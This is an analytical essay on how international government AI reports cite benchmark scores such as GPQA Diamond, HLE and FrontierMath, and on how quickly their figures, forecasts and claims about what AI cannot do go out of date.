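The reports use benchmark scores to show how far AI has come and how much room is left, and both conclusions depend on the answer key. A summary for governments arguably can't list every technical fault, and leaving out errors in the key would be fair if the scores were used only to rank models, because those errors rarely change which model comes first.

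### How quickly the statements dated

The 85% for GPQA Diamond was out of date in about a month, when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month as the second Report, answered more than 95% of the questions correctly. The UN panel's 95% has dated much less, but only because scores on the test can hardly go any higher. The panel's 45% for HLE was ten points below the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard by the autumn.

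Forecasts also fared poorly. The second Report cites experts who gave a 50% chance that models would reach a score of 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel reported a score of 88%. The comparison is loose because the forecast may cover a different set of problems and errors in the benchmark had not yet been corrected. If 42% of the original problems were impossible to get right, even a perfect model could have scored only 58%, which is below the 75% forecast for 2030.

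The second Report's evidence became dated mainly because the Report is yearly, and less because of the delay before publication. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out at the beginning of February, which is quick for a text that specialists from over 30 countries had to review. But each edition remains the latest for a year, so evidence that is two months old at publication is fourteen months old by the end of that year, and eight months old on average. In the eight months from August 2025, the best HLE score in these documents rose from 26% to 45%.

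### Caution and speed

The case for a slow and cautious synthesis is that governments need statements they can rely on when they disagree about much else. "Over 80%" is imprecise, but it was true in February 2026 and will stay true. Review by many countries also makes it harder for any government to dismiss the findings as another country's propaganda or a company's marketing. It also often takes time to establish what new results show. A report that rushed to include every developer's HLE score would have mixed results from tests with and without tools, making progress look faster than it was.

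This argument would be stronger if the reviewers had checked the numbers. Careful review seems to have improved the wording more than the data, since the FrontierMath figures differ between documents with the same chair and the claim about PhD-level experts has no source for the models' scores.

Bengio and colleagues, who lead the yearly report, argued in their opinion article that no annual report could capture the pace of change, and the second Report describes itself and similar reviews as "static snapshots". Low figures are also harmful if a government uses them to decide how urgently to prepare. An official who read in February 2026 that AI could not solve problems requiring novel insight might reasonably have put off planning for AI that does original research, but the evidence changed about six months later.

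More frequent updates help, and the UN panel plans to issue short briefs between its main reports. But updates alone can't keep the evidence current, since even the Key Update's companion article was out of date within weeks. Leaderboards already publish new scores much faster than any panel could. A panel can add the information that leaderboards leave out, such as whether the model had tools, which version of the test it took, who the human experts were and how many answers in the answer key are wrong.

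Lists of what AI can't do need the most care, because they go out of date without any visible sign. Writing "No model had solved an open problem of this kind by November 2025" instead of "cannot" would have been just as useful to a government, and a reader in August 2026 would have known exactly what to check.
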